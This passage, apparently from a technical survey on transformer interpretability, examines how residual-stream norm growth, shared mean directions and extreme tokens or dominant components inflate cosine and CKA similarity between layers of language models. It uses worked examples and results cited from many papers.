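Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) repeated these measurements in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, using short stories about family relations and models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama families. In most of the models, later updates were smaller relative to the state before the layer. The updates were close to orthogonal to the state in the middle layers and pointed increasingly along it after that. The main exception was Phi-1, where the trend in direction appeared reversed. The plots omit the first quarter of the layers and the last layer, because the first few updates and the last one are so much larger that they would hide the differences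 among the rest.

*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the cosine similarity between the states at neighbouring layers in seven sizes of the OPT language model. The median was above 0.95 in every size. In OPT-175B, the similarity was around 0.99 from the second layer onwards, and the first layer changed the state most. If the updates were orthogonal to the old state, a cosine of 0.95 would mean an update 33% as long as that state, and 0.99 would mean one 14% as long. Similarity also fell as the layers got further apart, as it would if small changes accumulated.

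Liu and colleagues' system speeds up text generation by predicting which attention heads and neurons a layer will need. Because the state changes slowly, the system can make this prediction from the input to an earlier part of the network.

The six average ratios from Gahtan and colleagues use the state after the layer. The last column below shows the average ratio that equal-size, orthogonal updates would produce if the stream started from zero. This is the mean of 1/√l over the layers.

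| Model | Layers | Update length / new state length | Equal-size, orthogonal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Most of the fall from 0.54 to 0.18 would occur even if every layer in every model added the same amount of new content, because a deeper model has more layers that add to a state whose norm is already large. The fall does not by itself show that layers in deep models add less.

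We cannot distinguish the two kinds of growth from averages like these. In a 32-layer stack, a constant ratio of 0.31 gives exponential growth of about 5% per layer. Equal-size updates give the same average ratio, but the ratio falls from 1 at the first layer to 0.18 at the last. We need the sizes of the individual updates to find out which case a trained model resembles.

### A reference with the measured update sizes

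Gahtan and colleagues use those sizes in a second version of the orthogonal-update reference. The updates are still uncorrelated, but each has the size it has in the trained model instead of all being equal. If norm growth explained why trained layers are more alike than those in the original reference, the new reference should have a lower effective depth, closer to the measured one.

In fifteen of the sixteen models it has a higher one. The table shows six of them. I calculated the size-matched references from the shortfalls that Gahtan and colleagues report.

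| Model | Equal-size reference | Size-matched reference | Shortfall from the first | Shortfall from the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.92 | 2.5 | 26% | 42% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.94 | 3.7 | 41% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 2.5 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.94 | 1.8 | 21% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.97 | 4.3 | 31% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 1.96 | 4.5 | −17% | 49% |

In every model except Mistral-7B, the late updates are large enough that they would make late states quite different from early ones if the updates were uncorrelated. Yet the trained layers are more alike than the equal-size reference in every model except Gemma-3-12b, so growth does not explain the excess similarity but makes it larger. Gemma-3-12b is above the equal-size reference but 49% below the size-matched one.

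Gahtan and colleagues also added the measured starting state to the size-matched reference, because a large starting state would make the layers more alike. The shortfall did not change at the reported precision in nine models, and it fell by at most 2.4 percentage points in the others. Correlation between the updates therefore remains their main explanation.

"Size" in this test means how much the updates vary from passage to passage. When a layer adds the same vector to every passage, the states get longer but this variation is unaffected, so the sizes in the test can differ from those in a plot of state length.

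### Why a cosine near 1 does not mean a vanishing update

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, go a step further than calling the updates small. They propose that deep attention layers learn during training to suppress their own output, and they support this partly with a proof. Let X be the state and U the attention output. As cos(X, X + U) approaches 1, they argue, the length of X + U must approach the length of X, and X · U must approach 0. They then use the reverse triangle inequality,

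| ‖X + U‖ − ‖X‖ | ≤ ‖U‖

and conclude that ‖U‖ must go to 0.

The first step fails for any update that points in the same direction as the state. If X is (3, 4) and U is also (3, 4), the new state is (6, 8). The cosine between the old and new states is 1, but the length has doubled, X · U is 25, and the update is as long as the old state.

The inequality sets a minimum for the length of U, but the second step uses it as a maximum. For example, a state can go from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) without changing length, even though the update has a length of 7.1. If both conditions from the first step held exactly, U would have to be zero by the Pythagorean theorem, but a cosine of 1 guarantees neither condition.

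A cosine near 1 between the old and new states limits the part of the update at right angles to the old state. At a cosine of 0.99, that part is 14% as long as the new state. Because this limit is relative to the length of the state, updates can keep their full length while the cosine approaches 1, as long as the state keeps growing.

Saikumar and Varghese also have direct evidence that does not depend on the proof. Using 1,024 sequences, they measured the ratio of the attention output to the state before it in the 40-layer LLaMA-13B. The ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, 0.4 to 0.5 in layers 2 to 4, and 0.3 in layers 5 to 16. It was below 0.15 after layer 22 and about 0.08 at layer 40.

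These ratios show that attention contributes relatively little in the deep layers, but small contributions can add up. If the attention outputs of layers 23 to 40 were orthogonal and each 8% to 15% as long as the state, together they would rotate the state by 19 to 35 degrees. The ratio can also fall while the outputs grow, as in Llama 3.1 70B, where they get longer with depth but more slowly than the state does.

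Saikumar and Varghese's method of computing the ratio could also lower it. They sum the lengths of the attention outputs over all tokens and divide by the summed lengths of the states. A few tokens with extremely long states, often including the first token, can then make the ratio small even if attention changes the other tokens considerably.

### Dot products and distances

Measures that do not divide out length, such as the dot product and the Euclidean distance between neighbouring states h_i and h_(i+1), respond directly to growth. The Euclidean distance is the length of the update. The two measures behave as follows in the three cases above.

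| Kind of update | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size, orthogonal | rises towards 1 | constant | grows in proportion to i |
| Constant fraction of the state, orthogonal | constant | grows by a factor of g per layer | grows by a factor of g² per layer |
| Constant fraction of the state, parallel | always 1 | grows by a factor of g per layer | grows by a factor of g² per layer |

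If the norm grows by 4.5% per layer and the cosine between neighbours is the same at both depths, the distance between neighbours is 4.9 times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5, and the dot product is 24 times as large. Someone comparing layers by distance would conclude that the late layers change the state most, but would conclude that they are most alike if they used the dot product as a similarity score.

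Distance is a good measure of how much a layer adds in absolute terms, and when updates are equal in size, it is the same for every layer. It is less useful for judging how much the next layer's input has changed, because that layer operates on a normalized copy of the state. If each state is first scaled to length 1, the distance equals √(2 − 2cos), which contains the same information as the cosine.

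Growth also affects measures that add up distances over the whole network. For example, Gahtan and colleagues divide the straight-line distance from the first state to the last by the total length of the path between them. If the updates of a 32-layer model grow by 4.5% per layer, the second half of the layers accounts for about two thirds of the path length, so the result depends more on those layers.

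Norm growth leaves linear CKA unchanged only when the states of all inputs grow by the same factor. For example, suppose four inputs have the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the next layer doubles the last two. Each state keeps its direction, so every input's cosine similarity between the two layers is 1, but the CKA between the layers is 0.86.

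## A mean direction shared by all tokens, and what subtracting it does

Papers often cite anisotropy, the tendency of unrelated tokens' states to point in similar directions, as a reason neighbouring layers look alike. Anisotropy can have this effect only if the tokens' shared direction is similar in both layers.

### Splitting each state in two

Average all the states after layer i over a dataset and call the result m_i. The state of a token x is then

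h_i(x) = m_i + t_i(x)

where t_i(x) is the token-specific part, the difference between this token's state and the average. These differences average to zero, so the mean squared length of a state is ‖m_i‖² plus the mean squared length of the token-specific parts. Let a_i be the share that belongs to the mean:

a_i = ‖m_i‖² / average of ‖h_i(x)‖²

The token-specific parts have the remaining share, 1 − a_i. For one token in two layers, the dot product is

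h_i(x) · h_j(x) = m_i · m_j + m_i · t_j(x) + t_i(x) · m_j + t_i(x) · t_j(x)

The two middle terms disappear in the average over all tokens. Dividing by the root-mean-square length of the states in each layer gives

average cosine ≈ √(a_i a_j) · cos(m_i, m_j) + √((1 − a_i)(1 − a_j)) · s

Here s is the similarity of the token-specific parts, calculated as their average dot product divided by the product of their root-mean-square lengths. The formula is exact if all states in a layer have the same length, but it can be far off if a few are much longer than the rest.

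Suppose that a is 0.8 in both layers, the two means have a cosine of 0.98, and s is 0.5. The total is then 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.88, of which the mean contributes 0.78. The total would be 0.78 if the token-specific parts were unrelated and 0.98 if they were identical, so the plain cosine is a poor measure of how individual tokens changed.

### The means have to line up

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between random pairs of tokens in one layer. Two random tokens have only the mean in common, so this average is roughly a_i. It doesn't show whether m_i points the same way as another layer's mean. The next table keeps s at 0.5 and varies the other two quantities.

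| Cosine between the two means | Total if a = 0.2 | Total if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Anisotropy is equally strong throughout the last column, but the layers range from very similar to almost unrelated. When a is the same in both layers, the total similarity is a weighted average of the cosine between their means and the cosine between their token-specific parts. A mean shared by all tokens therefore raises the similarity if the means are more alike than the token-specific parts, and lowers it if they are less alike.

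A simple control for this is to compare one token's state in layer i with the state of a different, randomly chosen token in layer j. The average cosine between them is √(a_i a_j) · cos(m_i, m_j), the first term of the formula. Subtracting it from the same-token average leaves the second term. In the worked case, the different-token average is 0.78, and subtracting it leaves 0.10.

The two tokens should come from different texts, because tokens in one text also share its context. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that in Llama, similarity between tokens of the same prompt rises through the layers, while similarity between different prompts stays roughly constant.

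A random-pair baseline computed within one layer doesn't work for comparing two layers. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) introduced this baseline to judge how much a word's vector changes with its context, and subtracted the average similarity of random pairs in the same layer. This is correct for comparisons inside a layer, but between two layers whose mean vectors are at right angles, it could subtract 0.8 from a similarity of 0.10.

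The means of neighbouring layers usually point in similar directions because the mean, like the state itself, is a running sum. Averaging h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l over all tokens gives m_l as m_(l-1) plus the average update. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, compared the means of the normalized inputs to the feed-forward blocks in Phi-2, a 32-layer language model. The cosine between means was 0.99 for adjacent layers and about 0.97 for layers four apart. It fell to 0.81 between layers 6 and 22 and to 0.24 between layers 6 and 30.

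The alignment differs in other models. Tuomi found a cosine of 0.96 between layers in the middle of the network in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.95 in GPT-2-medium, but only 0.74 in TinyLlama and 0.41 in Pythia-1.4B. An untrained copy of Pythia-1.4B had 0.67. The alignment of the means should therefore be measured, rather than assumed, for layers that are far apart.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) applies the different-token control to the updates of a Llama model. The average cosine between adjacent layers' updates was −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so the shared mean direction contributes almost nothing to the similarity of neighbouring updates in that model.

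### How large the mean is

Ethayarajh's measurements made anisotropy widely known. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the average cosine between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to nearly 1 in the last layer. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports 0.885 for the last layer and attributes most of it to a single coordinate. Such values are too high to be due to chance. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that the averages in typical transformers for several kinds of data are far above the range for random vectors with no preferred direction.

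Adler, Byers and Crovella measured the mean directly in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B (*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, 2026). They averaged all occurrences of each of the 1,000 most frequent token types, then averaged the 1,000 results. The last column below is an estimate of *a*, calculated from their figures as 1 / (1 + (distance / length)²).

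| Model and layer | Length of the mean | Average distance of a type from the mean | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, 10 | 99.1 | 67.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, 1 | 33.8 | 66.8 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2, 6 | 50.2 | 54.8 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2, 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2, 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.70 |

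The GPT-2 estimates agree well with Ethayarajh's random-pair cosines. They are probably somewhat too high for single tokens, because averaging the occurrences of each type beforehand removes the differences between them.

Much of the norm growth in these two models comes from growth of the mean. From layer 1 to layer 12 of GPT-2, the length of the mean grows by a factor of 10.9, while the types' distance from the mean grows by a factor of only 4.3. This turns every state towards the direction of the mean. The effect on the cosine between two layers again depends on whether their means point in the same direction.

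In other models the mean is much smaller. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* reports an average cosine of around 0.8 between the last states of different prompts in a Pythia model, but only around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models. In Phi-2, Tuomi found that the mean is 33% to 44% as long as a typical state. Squaring gives an a of only 0.11 to 0.19. (These figures leave out the first 16 positions of each document, where extreme tokens tend to occur.)

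When a is 0.2, anisotropy can contribute at most 0.2 to the cosine between two layers, even if their means are perfectly aligned. Csordás and colleagues attributed the cosines near 1 between neighbouring states in Llama 3.1 70B to anisotropy. If that model resembles the Llama model measured here, most of the similarity must come from the token-specific parts, which accumulate from layer to layer as the full states do.

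The mean can grow or shrink relative to the activations during training. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked √a, the length of the mean relative to the root-mean-square length of the activations, while they trained Qwen3-0.6B. It generally rose with training, most in the early and middle layers. In an untrained copy of Phi-2, the mean was 54% to 78% as long as a typical state, well above the proportion in the trained model. The two results are compatible because Cao and colleagues compared earlier and later checkpoints and did not include the randomly initialized model.

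### Averaging over tokens strengthens the mean

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, report some of the highest cosine values. They compared 10,000 random pairs of programs in three code models. Across layers, the average cosine ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 in StarEncoder, from 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama-7B and from 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. But each vector is the average of all the token states in a program, and that averaging itself raises the cosine.

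Every token in a program contains the same m_i, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The token-specific parts point in different directions and partly cancel. If they are independent, the average of n of them has a squared length only 1/n as large as before. The share of the mean becomes

a(n) = n·a / (n·a + 1 − a)

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the same relationship for two texts of m and n tokens. The expected cosine between the texts is √(a(m) · a(n)), which rises with the length of either text, whatever they contain.

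The effect on a comparison between layers can be large. Take a = 0.2, means with a cosine of 0.98, and token-specific parts with a similarity of 0.5:

| Tokens averaged | Share of the mean | Similarity between the layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The model is the same in every row. An average cosine of 0.74 between programs of 100 tokens could arise from an a of only 0.03 in single tokens. Real programs would need a larger a, because tokens in the same program are related and cancel less when averaged.

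Mitra and Kumar tested whether the effect could explain a claim that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Such claims often rely on cosines between averaged states, and Python programs tend to have fewer tokens. Across 164 programming problems in four code models, the ratio of program lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how similar to Python other languages appeared. Random vectors with a shared mean showed the same dependence on length. When Mitra and Kumar used CKA on matched tokens in CodeLlama-7B, the relationship with length became much weaker and changed sign.

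### Subtracting the mean

Mean-centering removes the first term of the formula. The procedure for comparing two layers is:

1. Run the model over a dataset and save every token's state after both layers.
2. Average the states of each layer separately, to get m_i and m_j.
3. Subtract m_i from every state in layer i, and m_j from every state in layer j.
4. Compute the cosine between the two centered states of each token, and average over tokens.

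Suppose two tokens have the states (5, 1) and (5, −1) in one layer and (5, −1) and (5, 1) in the next. Each token's states in the two layers have a cosine of 0.92. The mean over tokens is (5, 0) in both layers, and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the first layer and (0, −1) and (0, 1) in the second. The centered cosine is −1 for both tokens because the difference between them has reversed direction.

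The mean depends on the data. Tuomi found a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 between Phi-2's means on two sets of prose, but only 0.76 to 0.84 between its means on prose and code. Subtracting a prose mean from the states of code would therefore leave part of the shared direction in place. Diera and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the same pool of texts they compare.

Researchers can also subtract the mean of a smaller group of tokens. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) measures how similar the patches of an image are to one another in each layer. The plain cosine similarities are high in most layers. Once each image's own mean is subtracted, similarity drops steeply, levels off and then rises across the layers, a pattern that the plain values largely hid.

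LayerNorm's subtraction of a mean over one token's coordinates does not have this effect. In the small example, it would subtract 3 from each coordinate of (5, 1), giving (2, −2), and 2 from each coordinate of (5, −1), giving (3, −3). The results still point the same way. This subtraction removes only the direction in which all coordinates are equal, while the layer mean can lie in any direction. In Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm, the normalized inputs to the feed-forward parts still have a clear mean across tokens.

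CKA already subtracts the dataset mean, so a shared mean cannot explain the high adjacent-layer CKA values that Gahtan and colleagues found. Centering also does not remove the effect of accumulation, because the centered state after a layer is the centered state before it plus a centered update. If the centered updates are uncorrelated and equal in size, the cosine between layers i and j is again √(i/j). Some dominant directions also survive centering, because tokens differ strongly along them.

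Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, centered states in this way before comparing adjacent layers. They wanted to know whether one sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks states down into interpretable components, could serve all layers of a model. Over 10 million tokens, the average cosine similarity between the centered states of adjacent layers was higher in larger Pythia models.

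They give norm growth as the reason for centering. But cosine similarity already ignores the length of the states, so subtracting the mean actually controls for the shared direction. Their result shows that the trend with model size does not depend on a growing mean. Accumulation could still produce much of the trend, because larger models generally have more layers. If each layer adds an unrelated update of equal size to a running sum, neighbouring states halfway through the model have a cosine similarity of 0.93 in a 12-layer model like Pythia-160M and 0.96 in a 24-layer one like Pythia-1.4B.

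### Is the shared mean an artefact?

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is a defect to remove or a structure that models use, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews both positions. Early work treated it as a defect because it makes unrelated texts look similar, which distorts search and other tasks that rely on similarity. Ethayarajh notes that subtracting the mean from older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, improved results on several language tasks. Adler and colleagues compare predicted states with real ones, and they need to subtract the mean because the shared offset would otherwise dominate every score.

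The mean also makes it harder to train with 4-bit numbers, because a few very large values make it hard to represent the ordinary ones accurately. Cao and colleagues found that in the deep layers of Qwen3-0.6B late in training, the mean accounted for about 95% of the squared size of a typical extreme value. Their method keeps the mean in the computation, but stores the mean and the remainder as separate 4-bit numbers and adds their contributions together. This reduced the loss penalty relative to 16-bit training from 2.70% to 1.19%.

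However, Bernas and colleagues cite evidence that some measures of anisotropy are unreliable, and that representations can't always form clusters and also be spread evenly across all directions. A few dominant directions may also help a model generalize by reducing the number of dimensions it effectively uses. These arguments make it plausible that anisotropy has a useful role, but they don't identify what that role is.

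Tuomi finds that in the feed-forward parts of Phi-2, the mean keeps most neurons off until something specific to the token turns them on. Each neuron takes the dot product of its weights with the normalized state, adds a learned bias, and is active when the result is high enough. The dot product of the weights with the mean is negative for most neurons and typically about 50 times as large as the bias.

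To test this, Tuomi removed the component along the mean direction from the states entering layer 10. The share of clearly active neurons rose from about 1% to about 10%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction raised it by 0.15 percentage points. Removing the mean direction also changed the model's predictions much more than removing the random one. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities moved, was 0.52 for the mean direction and 0.022 for the random direction. Replacing the mean direction with that of layer 18, which has a cosine of 0.94 with layer 10's, gave a divergence of 0.004.

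Removing the mean direction also switched neurons on in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. But in two OPT models, a learned bias in LayerNorm almost exactly cancels the effect of the mean. The experiments used fairly small models, and they do not show that a model needs a mean as large as the one in GPT-2's last layer. In Phi-2, the mean has less than a fifth of the squared length and is still important.

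The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because subtracting a mean during analysis doesn't change the model's computation. A centered cosine is appropriate for measuring how much a layer changed the differences between tokens. It is less suitable for measuring how much the next layer's input changed, because that input includes the mean. For example, if a layer adds the same vector to every token, its output has a centered cosine and a CKA of exactly 1 with its input, but that vector can change which neurons are active in every later layer.

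## A few extreme tokens and dominant directions that survive mean-centering

Mean-centering removes what all tokens have in common but keeps the differences between them, and in trained networks a few of these differences are very large. One token's state can be hundreds of times as long as the others, or the tokens can vary far more along one direction than along the rest. The similarity of two layers may then depend almost entirely on that token or direction.

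### How CKA can come down to one component

Principal component analysis splits the centered states of a layer into components. The first component is the direction along which the inputs differ most, the second is the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. For each component i, let λ_i be the variance along it. Let u_i list the positions of the n inputs along it, scaled so that u_i has length 1. The n-by-n table of dot products between inputs is then

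XXᵀ = λ_1 u_1u_1ᵀ + λ_2 u_2u_2ᵀ + …

Write μ_j and v_j for the same quantities in a second layer. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two layers' tables. The dot product of u_iu_iᵀ and v_jv_jᵀ is (u_i · v_j)², so the dot product of the full tables is a sum of these squares, each multiplied by λ_i μ_j. The u vectors within a layer are at right angles to one another, which makes the length of its table √(Σ λ_i²). This gives the form of CKA that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2020:

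CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (√(Σ_i λ_i²) √(Σ_j μ_j²))

If the first component has nearly all the variance in both layers, only the term with i = j = 1 matters. Its factor λ_1 μ_1 cancels against the denominator, which leaves

CKA ≈ (u_1 · v_1)²

This is the squared cosine between the two leading vectors. They have one entry per input, so CKA is high when the same inputs lie far out along the first component in both layers. The component can point in a different residual-stream direction in each layer, because CKA ignores rotation.

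A component can dominate even when it holds much less than all the variance, because the formula squares the variances. Suppose two layers have the same first component, and each divides its remaining variance equally among 100 components that are unrelated to the other layer's.

| Share of variance in the first component | CKA between the layers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.86 |
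| 50% | 0.99 |

In the last row, half the variance is completely different in the two layers, but CKA is almost 1. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) also traces CKA's sensitivity to high-variance components to this squaring. In synthetic data from *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing the first component, which has about 60% of the variance, lowers CKA with the original data to 0.27.

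Small components can still matter to what a model can do. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the difference measured by CKA exceeded the typical difference between BERT models trained from different random starts. This took deleting 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the states had dropped from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

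### Blocks in image networks

Nguyen and colleagues used the decomposition to explain the blocks they had found in image classifiers. In networks with a block, the first component explained a large share of the variance in the block's layers, and a heatmap of (u_1 · v_1)² looked much like the CKA heatmap. Removing the first component from every layer nearly erased the block. In networks without a block, the first component explained a small share of the variance, and its heatmap looked quite different from the CKA heatmap.

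Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, then looked for the images responsible. Most images had small values along the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These few had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another run of the same network. Their states also had much larger norms than the median in the layers of the block, and an image of only the background colour produced states with even larger norms.

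Leaving out the 10% of test images with the largest values made the block disappear in all three runs examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The network had not changed, so the block depended on which images were used to compare the layers. Penalizing the first component during training whenever it accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance also prevented blocks, without reducing accuracy.

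Both studies concern networks that were large relative to their training data. Language models learn from far more data, so the same cause may not apply to them, but they have extreme inputs of their own.

### Massive activations in language models

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single number in a state whose size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short text has at most four massive activations among some 40,000 numbers. They occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has them, while in Mistral-7B they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of".

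Massive activations are present only in the intermediate layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early layers write the extreme values into the residual stream, mainly through their feed-forward parts. The values stay there until one or more layers near the end cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

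| Model | Layers | Extreme values appear in layer | Extreme values disappear in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Centering hardly affects such a token. In a text of n tokens, subtracting the mean removes only 1/n of the extreme state's contribution to the total squared length. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the first token's state has length 100 while each of the others has length 1. The first state's squared length is 10,000 and the others' add up to 999, so the first token accounts for about 91% of the total.

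Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that the first component must then dominate. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state, R the summed squared lengths of the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Before centering, the squared size of the first component is at least M + αR. When they removed what the first feed-forward part adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, that token's state stayed within twice the length of the others. The entropy of the components, which is low when one dominates, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

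An extreme token can produce both the bright interior of a block and its edges. Suppose the states in the 1,000-token text all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A layer makes the first state 100 times as long and leaves the other 999 unchanged. Each token's states before and after this layer have a cosine of exactly 1, but the CKA between the two sets of states is 0.03. If the following layers preserve the long state, their CKA with one another is about 0.99 or higher, even if they completely rearrange the other 999 states while keeping them at right angles to it. CKA drops again at the layer that cancels the extreme values.

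On a heatmap, this looks like one long stage of processing between two abrupt changes, even though almost every token stayed the same at the first change and could have changed within the stage. The twelve-layer word-filling model shows a similar sharp drop between layers 5 and 6, but the CKA scores alone do not show whether extreme tokens cause it. More generally, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites work by Davari and colleagues showing that shifting a subset of the inputs can change CKA almost arbitrarily without changing what the network does.

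One token in 1,000 can change an average of per-token cosines by at most 0.002. But if researchers average the states before computing the cosine, one extreme token can determine the result, especially in short texts. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging the states over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, related or not, until the researchers left out the first token.

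Centering doesn't fully remove the extreme state from averaged texts of different lengths, even though the state is nearly the same in every text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in Qwen3-4B its direction stays almost constant across inputs and later layers. But averaging over T tokens divides the first token's state by T, so a state with norm 300 adds a vector of norm 3 to the average of 100 tokens and one of norm 0.6 to the average of 500. Centering subtracts the same mean from both averages, which leaves a large component that mostly reflects text length. The extreme values also vary somewhat from text to text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest one has a standard deviation of 141, which is only 6% of its mean but about 700 times the median activation.

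### Dominant directions without extreme tokens

A few components can also dominate when the data excludes the first token. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, used only the last token of each text. For each layer of two LLaMA-2 chat models, they computed the average CKA with nearby layers, then measured how similar the space spanned by the layer's top components was to the corresponding spaces in those nearby layers.

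In the 7B model, the first component was nearly the same in neighbouring layers throughout, so it could not explain where CKA dropped. The similarity of the top three components followed the CKA curve closely, including its drops at layers 4 and 12, but the match disappeared with the top ten. Across five datasets, the rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the top three components was 0.88 to 0.94 in the 13B model. In the 7B model it was 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets and 0.41 on the fifth, where using four components raised it to 0.79.

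These correlations show that the second and third components largely determine where CKA rises and falls in these models. They are less informative about its overall level, because a rank correlation doesn't depend on whether the values are near 0.5 or near 1.

Cosine similarity can also depend on very few coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine between random pairs of tokens into the contributions of individual coordinates. In layer 11 of XLNet, an older 12-layer language model, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. To test whether one coordinate also determined which pairs were more alike than others, they removed the coordinate that contributed most in layer 11 of BERT. The cosines computed without it explained only 5% of the variation in the original cosines.

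In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three coordinates varied so much between tokens that they still determined which tokens looked similar after mean-centering. The most reliable remedy was standardization, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It made the similarities between words agree better with human judgements in nearly all layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared tokens within a layer, but a few large coordinates can also dominate the cosine between layers, because all layers share the residual stream's coordinates. Suppose that after centering, the first coordinate of each state is either 10 or −10, and the other coordinates together have length 3. If a layer keeps the first coordinate and replaces the others with unrelated values of the same size, the centered cosine is 100/109, or 0.92. If there are 99 other coordinates with equal variance, standardizing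 each coordinate in both layers would reduce the cosine to about 0.01.

Leaving out a few tokens would not help here, because the coordinate is large for every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that are unusually large across many tokens. None of them had massive activations.

### Three controls in sixteen models

Gahtan and colleagues tested how far extreme tokens and dominant components affect effective depth, their summary of the CKA matrix. They compared their usual averages over passages, which are up to 512 tokens long, with three kinds of control:

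- To exclude the first token, they used only the state of the token immediately after it.
- To stop long states from dominating the average, they scaled each token's state to length 1 before averaging.
- To remove dominant directions, they deleted the top component, or the top three, from each layer's averaged states before computing CKA.

The table gives the percentage gap between the effective depth and the reference for unrelated updates of equal size. A larger gap means the layers are more alike, and a negative gap means they are less alike than in the reference. The second column shows the greatest length the first token's state reaches in any layer, relative to a typical token's.

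| Model | First-token length | Default | Second token only | Tokens scaled to length 1 | Top component removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310× | 24 | 41 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Mistral-7B | 203× | 21 | 33 | 42 | 35 | 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25× | 26 | 14 | 42 | 37 | 31 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 11× | −17 | 42 | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4× | 41 | 16 | 44 | 39 | 36 |
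| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5× | 41 | 35 | 41 | 36 | 34 |

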